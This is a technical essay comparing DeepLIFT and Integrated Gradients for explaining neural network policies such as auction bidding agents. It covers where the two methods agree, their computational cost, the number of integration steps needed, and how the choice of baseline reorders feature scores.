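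Arguably, none of this matters to someone who wants to explain a single trained policy, because there is no second network and the scores describe how this one gets to its output. DeepLIFT's scores for F₂, 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, are also defensible. If x₁ moves first, the output rises from 0 to 2, and moving x₂ then lowers it to 1. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, accept that DeepLIFT isn't implementation invariant, but expect the differences between equivalent networks to be slight.

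The other answer is that the weights are partly accidental. Sundararajan and colleagues note that random initialization may determine which of several equivalent sets of weights a network ends up with. An explanation that depends on which set it is includes something that we could not confirm by observing the policy's behaviour. An engineer who rewrites a network to run faster could change its DeepLIFT scores even if every bid stays the same.

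DeepLIFT seems reasonable for explaining one decision by one policy, but it is weaker for comparisons. If a researcher trains several agents and their DeepLIFT scores differ, some of the difference could come from how each network arranges its computation. Integrated Gradients rules out that cause, apart from numerical error.

### Credit that both methods miss

Agreement between the methods doesn't show that either has found every relevant input. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zeros, both methods gave x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, even though lowering x₂ below 1 would change the output. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, made up of the points (α, 3α). After the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller number, so the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and using more integration steps doesn't change the scores.

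A small change in the inputs can also move all the credit from one feature to the other. At (1, 1.01), x₁ gets the whole output of 1, but at (1.01, 1), x₂ gets it. Each input has changed by only 0.01, and the output is the same. RevealCancel gives each feature ½ at both points.

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a single unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). Here x₁ stands for chest pain and x₂ for pain that gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both symptoms are present and the baseline is all zeros, the unit outputs 0 at the baseline, at the input and at every point between them. Integrated Gradients and Rescale therefore give both symptoms a score of 0, even though the output would be 0.9 without the second symptom. RevealCancel gives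 0.45 and −0.45, which shows the conflict but understates its size.

Such conflicts seem to be common. Dejl and colleagues found that, on average, 49% of the neurons in their multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers) were involved in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. They use this figure to motivate their attribution method, CAFE, which separates positive and negative effects. A bidding policy could easily contain the same kind of conflict, with one feature raising a bid and another lowering it.

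### Gates and other products

The original DeepLIFT rules don't cover products of two changing values, which also occur inside some networks. The best-known case is the LSTM, a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. Its gates are units with values between 0 and 1 that multiply other units to control how much of each value enters or leaves the memory. An agent that has to remember earlier observations may well use such a network.

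Shrikumar and colleagues hoped that DeepLIFT would be especially useful for recurrent networks, where units often saturate, but they left open how to apply it to them. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that simply leaving the product's gradient unchanged breaks completeness. Their example is:

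h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂)

With an input of (3, 2) and a baseline of zeros, both factors rise from 0 to 2, so the output rises from 0 to 4. The gradient of a product with respect to one factor is the value of the other factor, which is 2 at the input. The multipliers through the two ReLUs are 2/3 and 1. DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4 and x₂ a score of 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The scores add up to 8, twice the actual change, because each factor gets credit for the whole product.

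Integrated Gradients needs no special rule for products, because it uses the gradient of the whole function at each point on the line. Its scores are 8/3 and 4/3, which add up to 4. Captum's averaging rule for products gives 2 and 2. This restores completeness, but the scores still differ from those of Integrated Gradients because the rule doesn't account for x₁'s factor staying at 0 for the first third of the line.

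Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain many multiplications. Their attention layers multiply values computed from each word by weights that depend on the words too, so both factors change between the baseline and the input. DeepLIFT's results on a transformer therefore depend heavily on how the software handles these multiplications.

### How close they are in practice

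Ancona and colleagues made the first broad comparison. They removed random sets of features from an input by setting them to zero, and measured how well the sum of the removed features' scores correlated with the change in output. They drew 100 sets of each size and averaged the correlation over a thousand inputs, for each of several networks that classified digits, photographs or film reviews. DeepLIFT, always with the Rescale rule, and Integrated Gradients gave very similar results except on the LSTM, and Ancona and colleagues called DeepLIFT a good and faster approximation of Integrated Gradients. On a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods gave equivalent results, because each word contributed almost independently of the others. Some of the agreement in such tests therefore comes from networks that behave almost linearly.

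In their 2018 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues scored hidden neurons in a digit classifier instead of its inputs. They reset the 10% of neurons in a layer that had moved furthest from their baseline values, and compared the actual change in output with the change the scores predicted.

| Method | Mean error, first convolutional layer | Mean error, second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
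| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| Gradient × change from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in the fully connected layers | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Changing DeepLIFT's rule made a much bigger difference than switching from DeepLIFT with Rescale to Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient did as well as both, so this network can't have saturated much, and the test was easy for all three methods.

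In the original DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues took 1,000 images of a digit and erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of each image, choosing the pixels whose scores most favoured the original digit over a target digit. Erasing the pixels chosen with DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule moved the classifier furthest towards the target. Integrated Gradients did about as well as the gradient times the input, and using 10 intervals instead of 5 made little difference.

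DeepLIFT's developers ran a DNA test that resembles the min function, since one of its tasks was to recognise sequences containing both of two patterns. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale all occasionally missed the relevance of one pattern, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. The developers chose their tests partly to show what RevealCancel adds, but its advantage is still plausible because the min example predicts it.

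The most relevant comparison for a bidding policy is probably by Dejl and colleagues, who used small networks on seven tabular datasets, such as credit applications and medical records. They measured infidelity, the error in using attribution scores to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. On the COMPAS data, about criminal defendants, Rescale and Integrated Gradients both had an infidelity of 12.01 for small changes. For larger changes, Rescale had 30.24 and Integrated Gradients 30.23. The two methods differed by no more than about half a percent on any dataset. Because they agree so closely, the better scores that Chrysopoulos reports for DeepLIFT in AuctionGym are probably due more to his set-up than to the Rescale rule.

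The picture is different for text. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared four attribution methods on BERTAgent, a model built on the transformer RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They used tweets, film reviews and accounts of verbal aggression, and two measures. Comprehensiveness is the change in output after removing the words with the largest scores, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the change after keeping only those words, so lower is better. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP were consistently the worst on both measures in all four datasets. They were also by far the fastest:

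| Method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| Sequential Integrated Gradients (one word at a time) | 4.6552 |
| Integrated Gradients, 300 steps | 0.4542 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.0467 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.0456 |

DeepLIFT took about a tenth of the time of Integrated Gradients, which Aghababaei and colleagues ran with 300 steps. They chose 300 because the completeness gap kept shrinking up to about that number, especially for short texts. Using fewer steps would have reduced the difference in time with little effect on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which hardly changed between 50 steps and 1,000.

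The comparison wasn't quite even, because Aghababaei and colleagues tried four baselines and several step counts for Integrated Gradients on these datasets but ran DeepLIFT with its reference implementation. Some of DeepLIFT's deficit could come from an untuned baseline, and some from the way the software handles attention. Their experiment can't separate these two causes, but it shows that the near-equality in small ReLU networks doesn't automatically carry over to transformers. *DeepFaith* (2025), which compares attribution methods on LSTM and transformer text classifiers, also reports a large gap between the two methods. On one faithfulness measure, Integrated Gradients scored 0.492 and DeepLIFT 0.032 for the same classifier.

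*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) found plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT about equally faithful on policies that plan delivery routes by choosing one stop after another. The test perturbs the stop with the highest attribution and counts how often the policy's decision changes. With plain gradients, the decision changed in about 47 to 52% of steps. Averaged over six versions of the policy, the rates for the three methods were within two percentage points of one another. But the methods disagreed about which family of encoders, the part of the network that reads the routing problem, they highlighted. An analyst could therefore reach different conclusions about the policies depending on the method, while reporting nearly the same faithfulness.

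## What the computation costs as data and inputs grow

On small ReLU networks, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients give nearly the same scores, so it makes sense to choose between them by running time. When Chrysopoulos explained 10,000 auctions, Integrated Gradients took more than 300 times as long as DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients needs more computation than DeepLIFT, but far less than 300 times as much.

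### Counting rows

The simplest way to compare costs is to count rows. A row is one input vector that the software sends forward through the network and then backward. For N inputs, the counts are:

| Method | Rows for N inputs | With 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | N, plus N for the baselines | 20,000 |
| Integrated Gradients, m steps | N × m | 500,000 with 50 steps |
| DeepSHAP, B baselines | N × B, plus as many again for the baselines | 200,000 with 10 baselines |

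Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists N for DeepLIFT and N × m for Integrated Gradients, but these figures omit the baselines. For DeepLIFT, Captum sends a copy of the baseline through the network with every input, even when all the copies are identical. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps therefore needs 25 times as many rows as DeepLIFT, rather than the 50 times implied by the matrix.

The number of rows determines the amount of arithmetic, and so roughly the time. Memory depends on how many rows the software handles at once, because it has to keep the units' values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Splitting 500,000 rows into 50 batches of 10,000 takes the same arithmetic as a single batch but a fiftieth of the memory. Very small batches are slow because modern hardware works on many rows in parallel and is partly idle when it has only a few. This is probably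 why Aghababaei and colleagues measured only a tenfold gap on their text model, although they ran Integrated Gradients with 300 steps.

Integrated Gradients is easy to run in batches because the software can compute all the points on the line from the baseline to the input in advance. Some of its variants lack this advantage. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compare several path methods on image classifiers and note that the computation time of each grows linearly with the number of steps. But Guided Integrated Gradients takes substantially longer per step because it builds its path one point at a time.

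### One backward pass covers every feature

The number of input features doesn't appear in any of these formulas. A backward pass starts at the output and computes, layer by layer, the slope of the output with respect to each unit. If the first hidden layer has 64 units, multiplying their 64 slopes by the weights between the inputs and that layer gives the slopes for all the input features at once, whether there are 5 or 50. DeepLIFT propagates its multipliers back through the network in the same way.

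More features do make each row more expensive, because the first layer needs a weight for every pair of feature and unit. Take a fully connected network with d inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output. A forward pass needs 64d + 64 × 64 + 64 multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each):

| Input features | Multiply-adds per forward pass | Relative to 5 features |
|---|---|---|
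| 5 | 4,480 | 1 |
| 50 | 7,360 | 1.6 |
| 28,224 | 1,810,496 | 404 |

The last row uses a common input size for Atari agents, a stack of four 84 × 84-pixel greyscale frames. The backward pass uses each weight once more, which roughly doubles every figure and leaves the ratios unchanged. Ten times as many features require only 1.6 times as much computation here because most of the small network's computation happens between its two hidden layers. With 28,224 features, nearly all the computation is in the first layer, so from there on it grows in proportion to the number of features. Atari agents usually have convolutional layers, which reuse a small set of weights across the image, so their figures differ.

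The auction model should be even less sensitive to the number of features. The context enters only the logistic regression, which has one weight per feature for each advertisement. With the default catalogue of 12 advertisements, going from 5 features to 50 adds at most 540 multiplications to a forward pass. Chrysopoulos found that the running time of all three methods barely changed over the input sizes he tried.

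This finding contradicts his explanation of why Integrated Gradients is slow. He writes that the integral needs several forward passes "per input dimension", which would make 50 features take ten times as long as 5. Captum's code joins the points on all the lines into one large batch and calls the gradient function once, which returns a slope for every feature of every row. The extra passes come from the steps along each line, and each pass covers all the features.

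Methods that change the inputs and watch the output do pay for every feature. Occlusion, in its simplest form, replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and records how much the output changes. Exact Shapley values are far more expensive, because they require the output for every possible subset of features. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, point out that the number of these terms grows exponentially with the number of features. For a single input, the methods need this many passes:

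| Method | 5 features | 50 features | 28,224 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, including the baseline | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 6 | 51 | 28,225 |
| Exact Shapley values | 32 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 10⁸⁴⁹⁶ |

Occlusion and Shapley values need only forward passes, each of which takes about half the computation of a forward and backward pass. With 50 features, occlusion therefore takes less computation than Integrated Gradients with 50 steps. Exact Shapley values for 50 features would take about 36 years per input at a million passes per second, so they are usually estimated by sampling. KernelSHAP uses a weighted sample of the subsets of features. Other methods sample random orders in which to switch the features, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even one order takes as many calls to the network as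 there are features, or 10,000 for an image of 100 × 100 pixels.

The perturbation test that Chrysopoulos uses to judge his explanations also changes one feature at a time. Running it on 10,000 auctions with 50 features takes 500,000 forward passes, the same number as Integrated Gradients with 50 steps. The test can therefore easily take more computation than the DeepLIFT explanations it evaluates.

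### The thesis's timings

Chrysopoulos measured how long each method took to explain the models of three agents, using processors on a student computing cluster at Edinburgh. These are all his timings, by number of examples:

| Method | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 8.43 s | 8.46 s | 9.07 s | 10.64 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 59.3 s | ~5 min | ~15 min | ~65 min |
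| DeepSHAP, 10 baselines | 10.51 s | 16.0 s | 40.40 s | 7.2 min |
| DeepSHAP, 100 baselines | 7.1 min | ~61.2 min | ~390 min | – |

Times marked "~" varied between runs, but their order of magnitude did not. Chrysopoulos concludes that only DeepLIFT scales reasonably with the amount of data, and adds that it handles 50,000 examples in less than a minute.

DeepLIFT's running time hardly depends on the number of examples in this range. An extra 9,000 examples add only 2.2 seconds, so about 8 seconds of every run must go to something else, perhaps loading the models. With Integrated Gradients, ten times as many examples take about 66 times as long, which the formula N × m can't explain.

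Sorting the same timings by rows instead of examples makes the pattern clearer. Chrysopoulos doesn't report how many steps he used, so the last column assumes 50, the default given on Captum's *Integrated Gradients* reference page. The row counts exclude the copies of the baseline.

| Rows | DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP | Integrated Gradients, if 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.43 s | |
| 2,000 | 8.46 s | |
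| 5,000 | 9.07 s | |
| 10,000 | 10.64 s and 10.51 s | |
| 20,000 | 16.0 s | |
| 50,000 | 40.40 s | 59.3 s |
| 100,000 | 7.2 min and 7.1 min | ~5 min |
| 200,000 | ~61.2 min | |
| 250,000 | | ~15 min |
| 500,000 | ~390 min | ~65 min |

DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP take almost exactly the same time when they process the same number of rows, as expected if rows determine the cost. For example, DeepLIFT on 10,000 examples takes about as long as DeepSHAP on 1,000 examples with 10 baselines. DeepSHAP takes about seven minutes for 100,000 rows, whether they come from 10,000 examples with 10 baselines or 1,000 examples with 100. Integrated Gradients doesn't follow the same pattern. At 500,000 rows, it takes about 65 minutes, while DeepSHAP takes about 390. However, the row counts for Integrated Gradients are based on an assumed 50 steps, and those for the other two methods leave out the baseline copies,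 so the counts aren't strictly comparable.

The time per row isn't constant even within a column. Doubling the rows from 50,000 to 100,000 multiplies DeepSHAP's time by more than ten and Integrated Gradients' time by about five. Some problem with large runs affects both methods.

Integrated Gradients therefore didn't need to take an hour on the same machine. Each input's attribution is a separate calculation, so Chrysopoulos could have run the method on ten batches of 1,000 auctions. At 59.3 seconds per batch, this would have taken just under 10 minutes instead of 65. Splitting the work would help DeepSHAP even more. Chrysopoulos called its calculation with 100 baselines intractable and left the last cell of his table empty. That calculation needs a million rows, which he could have split into 100 runs of 10,000 rows at about 10.5 seconds each, or 17.5 minutes in total. The split doesn't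 change the scores, since averaging the results from ten equal groups of 10 baselines gives the same result as averaging all 100.

Chrysopoulos says DeepSHAP may be slow partly because of its implementation. By his account, it averages over baselines at every layer before passing the result back, so a batch can contain many baselines but not many inputs. According to its documentation, Captum averages only after scoring each pair of input and baseline, so a batch can contain any mixture of pairs.

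### Why large runs slowed down

Memory limits are a likely cause of the slowdown. Captum's internal_batch_size option splits the rows of Integrated Gradients into chunks and processes them one after another. The option is off by default, so Captum processes all N × m rows in one batch. If that batch doesn't fit in memory, the calculation typically stops with an error on a graphics card. On an ordinary computer, it may continue but run far more slowly because the computer has to move data to and from its disk.

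In *Gradient memory Issue*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user ran out of memory on a 16 GB graphics card while computing Integrated Gradients, and the first advice was to set internal_batch_size. Alibi, a library from Seldon, also uses 50 steps by default, but it makes this problem less likely by splitting the work into batches of 100.

The thesis doesn't establish that memory was the cause, however, and the arithmetic gives some reason to doubt it. In the network with 50 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, each row requires storing about 300 numbers, or 1.2 kilobytes, so 500,000 rows would take about 0.6 GB, not counting the gradients. Most computers have room for that. If memory was the cause, either the cluster had tight limits or the program stored much more than it needed. Chrysopoulos also labels his figures as CPU time. If this means the time the processor was busy, it would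 leave out most of the time spent waiting for a disk.

An error in the code that joins the two bidding models could produce the same pattern. When PyTorch multiplies a column of N numbers by a row of N numbers, it returns an N × N table without a warning. The table takes 10 GB for 50,000 rows and 40 GB for 100,000, which would fit a sudden slowdown between those two sizes. Nothing in the thesis shows that this happened, but a record of memory use during a slow run would probably show whether it did.

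Smaller batches would help in either case. In Captum, each chunk must hold at least as many rows as there are examples, so 10,000 auctions with 50 steps would run in 50 chunks of 10,000 rows. Excluding the fixed 8 seconds, DeepLIFT took a little over 2 seconds for 10,000 examples. If a chunk of Integrated Gradients takes about as long, the whole calculation would take around two minutes.

From the methods alone, Integrated Gradients would take somewhere between two and ten minutes, and DeepLIFT would take ten seconds. That difference is hardly a reason to reject Integrated Gradients for a one-off analysis, but it is a stronger reason when someone needs to explain hundreds of policies or millions of decisions.

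### When the baselines grow with the data

Astronomers who used DeepLIFT to calculate Shapley values in 2022 published timings that look much worse. They ran the calculation on small shares of their validation and training data and estimated how long larger shares would take:

| Share of the data | Time | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 s | measured |
| 0.2% | 14.7 s | measured |
| 0.5% | 86.5 s | measured |
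| 1% | 347 s | measured |
| about 2% | 3,041 s | measured |
| 4% | 1.9 × 10⁵ s | estimated |
| 5% | 1.5 × 10⁶ s | estimated |
| 10% | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ s | estimated |
| 100% | 1.4 × 10⁹¹ s | estimated |

The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so the last figure would make a complete calculation impossible for anyone.

A simpler explanation for the measured times is that the number of inputs and the number of baselines grew together, as the table's description suggests. This kind of calculation usually takes the inputs to explain from one set of data and the baselines from another. If both samples grew, doubling the share doubled both numbers and multiplied the number of rows by four. From 0.2% to 1%, the share grows fivefold and the time 24-fold, very close to the square of 5. The first doubling only doubles the time, perhaps because fixed overhead matters more in such short runs. From 1%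 to 2%, the time grows almost ninefold instead of fourfold, which resembles the slowdown in the thesis.

In the estimates, each additional percentage point of data from 4% upwards multiplies the time by nearly 8. This is exponential growth, which nothing in DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP would produce. The estimates seem to extend the steep rise between the last two measurements. If the time instead grew with the square of the share of data used, the 1% measurement would imply 3.5 million seconds, or about 40 days, for all the data, and the 2% measurement would imply 88 days.

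The computation can take less than even 40 days because the number of baselines doesn't have to grow with the number of inputs, though there may be good reasons to use many. Explaining every input with the same 1% sample of baselines would take 100 times 347 seconds, or just under 10 hours, provided the software splits the work into batches of manageable size.

### How many steps are enough

The computation time of Integrated Gradients is proportional to the number of steps, so using 20 steps instead of 300 reduces it by more than 90%. The number of steps needed depends on how much the gradient changes along the line from the baseline to the input.

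In a ReLU network, the gradient along the line stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. With m evenly spaced points, the sum can misplace a jump by at most 1/m of the line, so a jump of size J causes an error of at most J/m in the average gradient. Doubling the number of steps halves this limit. The example network used to explain the two methods had one jump of size 1, a third of the way along the line. Four steps gave an average gradient of 1.75 for x₁ instead of 1.67, an error of 0.08, which is within the limit of 0.25. The Gauss–Legendre rule, which Captum uses by default, can be much more accurate when the gradient changes smoothly, but it loses most of that advantage at jumps.

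More input features don't directly require more steps, because the integral runs along a single line regardless of the number of dimensions. They could do so indirectly by making the line longer. If the features vary independently and by similar amounts, the typical distance from the average input grows with the square root of their number, so it is about three times as large with 50 features as with 5. Depending on the weights, a longer line may cross more points where units switch.

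Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300 steps in general but used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because that network was highly nonlinear. Later experiments fit this advice fairly well. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) uses Integrated Gradients to measure how much a concept, such as stripes, contributes to an image classifier's output. For every classifier, the scores from 20 steps had a rank correlation above 0.998 with those from 300 steps. This may be an easier case than starting from the pixels, because the integration starts from a layer inside the network and the gradient passes through fewer layers.

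*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the output among 16,384 routes through a network instead of a few features. On 1,012 images of the digit 3, the completeness gap was below 1% of the change in output even at the smallest number of steps. The ranking of the individual routes needed more steps to settle. At 64 steps, the top routes overlapped by more than 90% with those at 512 steps for the vast majority of images. Anyone who uses the completeness gap to decide when to stop adding steps could therefore stop before the ranking is reliable.

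Language models need many more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. The completeness gap stopped shrinking noticeably at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, and at about 1,000 for the Qwen model. Myana and colleagues describe 200 steps as standard practice for ordinary image classifiers. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) found that explanations of the image classifier InceptionV3 kept improving on the paper's tests as the number of steps increased from 8 to 64.

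One way to use fewer points is to place them where the gradient changes fastest. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) measures the gradient at evenly spaced points for about 1% of the images, averages its rate of change over all pixels, and uses that average to calculate the best positions, which it then reuses for the whole dataset. This should work best when the gradient tends to change in the same part of the line for most inputs.

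Another way to reduce computation is to use extra steps only where they are needed. *XU-RS* (2026) explains a language model's uncertainty by comparing a prompt with 128 references, which serve as baselines. It uses 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. That makes 73,216 gradient evaluations, or 27.9% of the 262,144 that 2,048 steps for every reference would require. The real saving is smaller, because finding out which references needed more steps also took computation. Nobody ran the full version, so it isn't clear how much accuracy is lost by using fewer steps.

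*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients whose scores vary less when the gradients are noisy. The variant also needs far fewer gradient evaluations to reach a given accuracy when it uses fixed points instead of random sampling. However, standard Integrated Gradients already uses fixed points, and the tests used simple functions of three variables with artificial noise, so the results are weak evidence that the variant would save time on a real policy.

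For the bidding agents, very few steps may be enough. One step gives the same rescaled scores as a thousand if the chosen advertisement stays the same along the line and the gradient at the point sampled isn't 0. More steps help when the chosen advertisement changes along the line, because the steps have to be fine enough to locate the change. Twenty steps would locate it to within 5% of the line's length. Comparing the rankings from 20 and 200 steps on a few hundred auctions would be an easy way to check this.

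### When a single gradient is exact

For some networks, Integrated Gradients needs no more than one gradient. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove this for networks whose output scales with their input:

F(αx) = αF(x), for every α ≥ 0

A ReLU network has this property if none of its units adds a constant (a "bias term"). Doubling the input doubles every weighted sum, and a ReLU preserves this doubling because it leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to 0. Common pooling operations, such as max and average pooling, also preserve the property.

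With a baseline of zeros, the points on the line are αx. Differentiating both sides of the equation with respect to xᵢ gives:

α × ∂F/∂xᵢ (αx) = α × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

Dividing by α shows that the gradient is the same at every point on the line except possibly the baseline itself. Its average is then simply the gradient at the input, and the integral becomes:

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

Without its constant, the worked network becomes F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (2, 1), the two sums are 3 and 1, and at position α they are 3α and α. Both ReLUs are on along the whole line, so the gradient is always 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The scores are 4 and 0, which add up to the output of 4. The original network needed more than one step only because its constant of −1 kept the first ReLU off for a third of the line.

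DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients in such a ReLU network. With a baseline input of zeros and no bias terms, every hidden unit has a baseline value of 0. Each ReLU's multiplier is therefore its output divided by its input, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, the same as its gradient. With this shortcut, the two methods also take the same amount of computation.

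Hesse and colleagues also prove that, with a baseline of zeros, if scaling the whole input by a factor a multiplies the output by aᵏ, the Integrated Gradients score for input xᵢ is xᵢ times its gradient, divided by k. A product of two inputs has k = 2. For example, an expected value of 15 cents times a shading factor of 0.6 gives a bid of 9 cents. The input times the gradient is 9 cents for each factor, which adds up to 18. Dividing by k gives 4.5 cents each, which adds up to the bid.

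Hesse and colleagues wanted a fast method mainly for use during training. Some developers add a penalty to the training objective that discourages a network from relying on certain features, which requires attributions at every training step. Hesse and colleagues cite a thirtyfold increase in training time when Liu and Avci did this with Integrated Gradients. Speed matters less for a policy that is explained only after training. Hesse and colleagues also found that leaving out the bias terms reduced accuracy surprisingly little in two application areas.

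The shortcut requires a baseline of zeros and a network without constants. Developers have to train the network without them from the start, because deleting them from a trained network would change its decisions. The shortcut also doesn't work with a sigmoid, because doubling a sigmoid's input doesn't double its output. AuctionGym's agents use a sigmoid to estimate conversion probabilities, so the shortcut doesn't apply to their bids.

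## Why the baseline can matter more than the method

The single-gradient shortcut works only with a baseline of zeros. Speed is a poor reason to choose that baseline, because the choice can change which feature gets the highest score even when DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree exactly.

### How a baseline reorders the features

Both methods explain a difference from the baseline, and a feature equal to its baseline value scores 0. In a linear model, where the output is Σ wᵢxᵢ, both give feature i the same score:

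wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

Here b is the baseline. Training sets the weight wᵢ, but the user chooses bᵢ. Changing b can therefore reorder the features even though the model stays the same.

People often choose a baseline without noticing. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that multiplying each weight by its feature's value explains a linear model correctly only for a baseline of zeros, even though it looks like the only sensible way to do it.

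Take a model with two features and weights of 1.0 and 0.5. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the absolute scores over many inputs gives:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Mean absolute score, x₁ | Mean absolute score, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| (0, 3) | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| (−1.5, 3) | 0 | 1.56 | 1.50 |

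A standard normal feature is on average 0.80 away from 0 and 3.00 away from 3. Moving the baseline value for x₂ from 0 to 3 therefore raises its score from half that of x₁ to almost twice that of x₁. x₂ scores higher than x₁ once its baseline value is more than about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. The baselines in the first and last rows give the same output, so each input's attributions have the same sum in both rows, but in the last row the two features have nearly equal scores.

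A value of 3 is extreme for a feature with a standard normal distribution, since only about one draw in 740 exceeds it. A baseline of zeros is just as extreme for any feature with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, such as an unscaled price or temperature.

After rescaling, the scores for an AuctionGym bid behave like those of this linear model as long as the agent would choose the same advertisement at every point from the baseline to the input. The two methods agree on such bids, so the scores depend on the baseline but not on which of the two methods is used.

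Some changes of baseline leave the ranking of features unchanged. If all the features have the same kind of distribution, moving each baseline value by the same number of standard deviations multiplies every average score by the same factor. The ranking changes only when the baseline moves further for some features than for others, relative to how much they vary.

In a linear model, we can also avoid the problem by measuring how much a feature's scores vary between inputs instead of averaging their absolute values. The standard deviation of wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) is the size of the weight times the standard deviation of the feature, so it doesn't depend on bᵢ. This gives 1.0 and 0.5 for all three baselines in the table. Subtracting one auction's scores from another's also cancels the baseline. Neither calculation removes the baseline's effect exactly in a nonlinear network, because the average slope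 depends on the baseline. Rescaling each auction's scores first also makes the results depend on the baseline again.

### What a baseline can stand for

Most features have no value that means "absent", although a baseline is usually described as representing a feature's absence. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zeros, a patient with a blood sugar of 0 gets a score of 0 for that feature, although such a level would be fatal. Likewise, a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels in an image, even when they make up the object that the network recognised.

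Sturmfels and colleagues try several other baselines to represent missing information in an image, and each has a flaw. The image furthest from the original in pixel values differs from it at every pixel, but contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy looks more like missing information, but it gives more credit to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise will match some pixels by chance, and those pixels get no credit.

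A baseline can instead be a typical input, such as the average of the data. The scores then reflect what is unusual about this input, so a feature at its average value correctly scores zero. This suits an analyst who wants to know why today's bid differs from the normal one, but not one who wants to know whether the agent uses a feature at all.

Some baselines are chosen for their output. For classifiers, Mamalakis and colleagues repeat the original Integrated Gradients paper's suggestion to use an input that carries no information and so favours no class. A bidding agent has no equally natural neutral point, because the estimated conversion probability is always above 0 and so the bid never reaches 0. One could use a context in which the agent makes its average bid, but many contexts lead to that bid, and they can give different scores, as the first and last rows of the table show.

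Finally, a baseline can be a contrast that somebody picks on purpose, such as yesterday's auction or the same auction with a different type of user. Mamalakis and colleagues show how much such a choice can change. They trained a small network on 70 of 80 runs of a climate model. It receives a map of one year's temperatures, with 10,512 grid cells, and estimates that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the runs, which removes most natural fluctuation. For one simulated map of 2022 the network's estimate is 15.4°C. They explained this single estimate with four baselines:

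| Baseline map | Estimate at the baseline | Total to divide | Where the scores are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean, the north Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | The north Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
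| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean, the north Pacific |

The Himalayas get a lot of credit when the baseline is the nineteenth century, but not when it is 0°C everywhere. One likely reason is that parts of the region have yearly averages close to 0°C, so they differ little from a baseline of zeros, whatever weight the network gives them. A region can also differ greatly from the baseline and still get little credit. The simulated 2025 has a strong El Niño pattern, which makes the eastern tropical Pacific very different from 2022, but the network seems to have learned to ignore El Niño.

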